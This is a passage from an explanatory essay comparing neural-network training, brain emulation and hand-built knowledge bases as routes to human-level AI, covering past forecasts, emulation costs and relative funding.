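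Classifying neural networks under one route or the other doesn't change any fact about the machines, so people who say that "biology won" or "engineering won" are mostly telling us which route they think neural networks belong to.

### Could any route have done it alone?

No route has passed the second test in practice. Trained networks use ideas from the study of brains and behaviour, run on stored-program computers, and depend on proof checkers for their best mathematical results.

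It is harder to say whether they *needed* all this. In the early 1800s, mathematicians calculated the orbits of comets with the method of least squares, which adjusts the numbers in a formula to make it fit the data. Someone might have built larger and larger formulas of that kind and arrived at something like a modern network without thinking about neurons. Nobody did, though, and the people who kept working on networks through the lean years were often trying to explain the brain.

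Work on simulating the brain now also draws on AI. Researchers could not have mapped a fly's brain without trained networks to trace the neurons in microscope images. The Allen Institute suggests that emulations could in turn lead to AI that learns from fewer examples and uses less energy, since the brain does both extremely well.

Trained models have also become by far the most productive writers of formal logic. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the new model took 30 hours to put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check. Williams thinks the 17 million lines of the Riemann proof probably exceed all the Lean code people had ever written.

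Cyc's staff wrote its facts by hand. A trained model could now write the sentences for the database of common sense that McCarthy wanted, but checking them would be harder. A proof checker can test whether one line follows from others, but a person or another model would have to judge whether half a table is a table. If a trained model already knows enough to write and check the database, it isn't clear what the database would add, except that people could read and correct it.

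Because of these exchanges, progress on the leading route is one of the main reasons to expect the others to speed up. This makes a race an imperfect comparison, since a runner gains nothing from an opponent's speed.

The image also assumes that everyone wants the same prize. De Toffoli and Duede argue that a proof should give people insight and that the AI proofs haven't, so they call the triumph empty. The Lean and Mathlib communities, who certified the Riemann proof, also look forward to mathematicians explaining its new ideas. Similarly, a trained network could reach human-level intelligence without giving people the understanding of intelligence that McCarthy wanted.

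### Emulation or other AI first?

Well-informed people disagreed for many years about whether brain emulation would arrive before other kinds of human-level AI. The economist Robin Hanson made the best-known case for emulation in *The Age of Em* (2016). He had asked experienced AI researchers what share of the distance to human level their own specialities had covered in the past twenty years. They typically said 5 to 10 per cent, and most had noticed no acceleration. At that rate, the whole distance would take 200 to 400 years. Emulation needed only better scanners, better models of cells and cheaper computers, all of which were improving, so Hanson expected it within about a century.

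The estimate went wrong because progress didn't stay at that rate. Hanson extrapolated from the experience of people who had mostly worked on one problem at a time, but a single training method later worked on nearly all of those problems. McCarthy had warned against this sort of forecast. Part of Hanson's argument still holds up well. He thought a machine could reach human level without anyone understanding how intelligence works. Training doesn't require that understanding either, and it takes far fewer resources than copying a brain.

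Nick Bostrom compared the routes in *Superintelligence* (2014) and thought that AI would probably come first. He argued that emulation couldn't take anyone by surprise, because it needed several difficult technologies that people would see coming, and he ruled it out for the next fifteen years or so. He thought AI might need only one more insight, which somebody could have at any time. With three years left, his forecast for emulation looks very likely to hold. But AI advanced through a long, expensive and very visible increase in computation, rather than a lone programmer's sudden insight.

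In 2005 Ray Kurzweil predicted that a machine would pass Turing's test by 2029. That date has held up well, but his expectation that much of the method would come from reverse-engineering the brain has held up less well.

Forecasters have recently tended to be too cautious about AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that a week before the proof appeared, forecasters still expected one in 2035. Hassabis previously forecast AGI in five to ten years. He shortened that to three to five years at the start of 2026, and now says two or three.

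Forecasts put emulation much further away. The Allen Institute reports that scientists expect to emulate a whole zebrafish or fruit fly in three to eight years and a human in a few decades. Schons gives a more detailed guess in *Building Brains on a Computer*, assuming that emulation of a small brain succeeds first. He thinks a convincing mouse emulation might cost about a billion dollars in the 2030s, and the first human emulation tens of billions by the late 2040s, though he allows another 20 to 50 years for the human. These dates barely overlap with current forecasts for AGI.

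### Can emulation catch up?

If human-level AI comes first, it will presumably help to finish the emulation. It could take over proofreading completely and design better experiments, but much of the work is physical. Neurons grown in a dish take one to three months to mature before anyone can experiment on them, and learning how cells change over time would need several batches. Researchers would then have to scan and emulate at least one mouse to check that they had recorded the right things before they cut up a human brain. Roughly, the cells would take three to twelve months, the mouse two to four and the human scan two to four, for a total of seven to twenty months with unlimited money and few setbacks.

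The emulation would also be expensive to run. It needs 1 to 3 petabytes of memory, and Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, holds 80 gigabytes, so it would take 12,500 to 37,500 chips. At a rough market price of $2 per chip per hour, that comes to $25,000 to $75,000 an hour. (This assumes that the program skips inactive synapses. If it updated every synapse at every step, the arithmetic would take around 150,000 chips.) An experienced professional might cost $200 an hour. Even if the emulation ran at five times the speed of a living brain, which is probably near the limit for that many chips, each hour of its thinking would cost at least $5,000, or 25 times the professional's rate.

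Chips will get cheaper, but that would help other AI as much as emulation. The human brain also has functions that a trained network doesn't need, such as controlling breathing and digestion, and it wasn't designed to run efficiently on a computer. An emulation would therefore have great difficulty competing for ordinary work. It is also unlikely to affect the period when human-level AI first arrives, because it would have to be ready in time and do something that neither a living person nor a cheaper machine could do.

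By the third test, trained networks probably have a lead in cost and general usefulness that emulation can't close. This doesn't contradict McCarthy, who claimed only that both routes should eventually succeed. A human emulation that arrived in 2070 would still be human-level AI, whatever other machines could do by then. It would also have uses even if trained networks stayed ahead, such as the Alzheimer's research and testing of new drugs that the Allen Institute mentions.

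### Five hundred people and an industry

The two routes have received very different amounts of support. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work on brain emulation. Funding specifically for emulation is probably tens of millions of dollars a year, while AI receives hundreds of billions. If we take $30 million and $300 billion, the ratio is 10,000 to one. Cyc cost about $200 million in total over three decades, which is less than six hours of AI spending at $300 billion a year.

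It is therefore a mistake to conclude from the slow progress of emulation that it can't work. Suppose you begin by thinking that a route is equally likely to be workable or hopeless, and let *s* be the chance that a workable route would have succeeded by now, given the effort people have put in. After seeing no success, the probability that the route is workable should be

(1 − s) / (2 − s)

If people have made a huge effort, *s* might be 0.8, and the probability falls from 50 per cent to 17. If the effort has been tiny, *s* might be 0.02, and the probability falls only to 49.5. In the second case you learn almost nothing from the failure, because you would have expected it anyway.

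Low funding for emulation partly reflects what informed people expect of it. Investors put hundreds of billions into trained networks because the networks were improving, and they would put more into emulation if it looked close to paying off. But informed people were badly wrong about neural networks around 1970, and anyone who took the lack of money and results then as proof that the method would fail would have dismissed the one that now leads.

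Money can't remove some obstacles, such as the scattering of light in brain tissue. But a complete map of a mouse's brain mainly requires money and better software, and even the Wellcome Trust's highest estimate of its cost is a small fraction of what companies spend on AI in a year.

Each route should be judged by how the effort spent on it compares with what its supporters said they needed. By that standard, Cyc's record is more discouraging than emulation's. Lenat got roughly the labour he had asked for, and the program still didn't learn to read for itself. Sandberg and Bostrom's programme has never had anything like the resources that emulating a human brain would require, but it has recently done rather well with the fly brain, for which the resources were nearly adequate.
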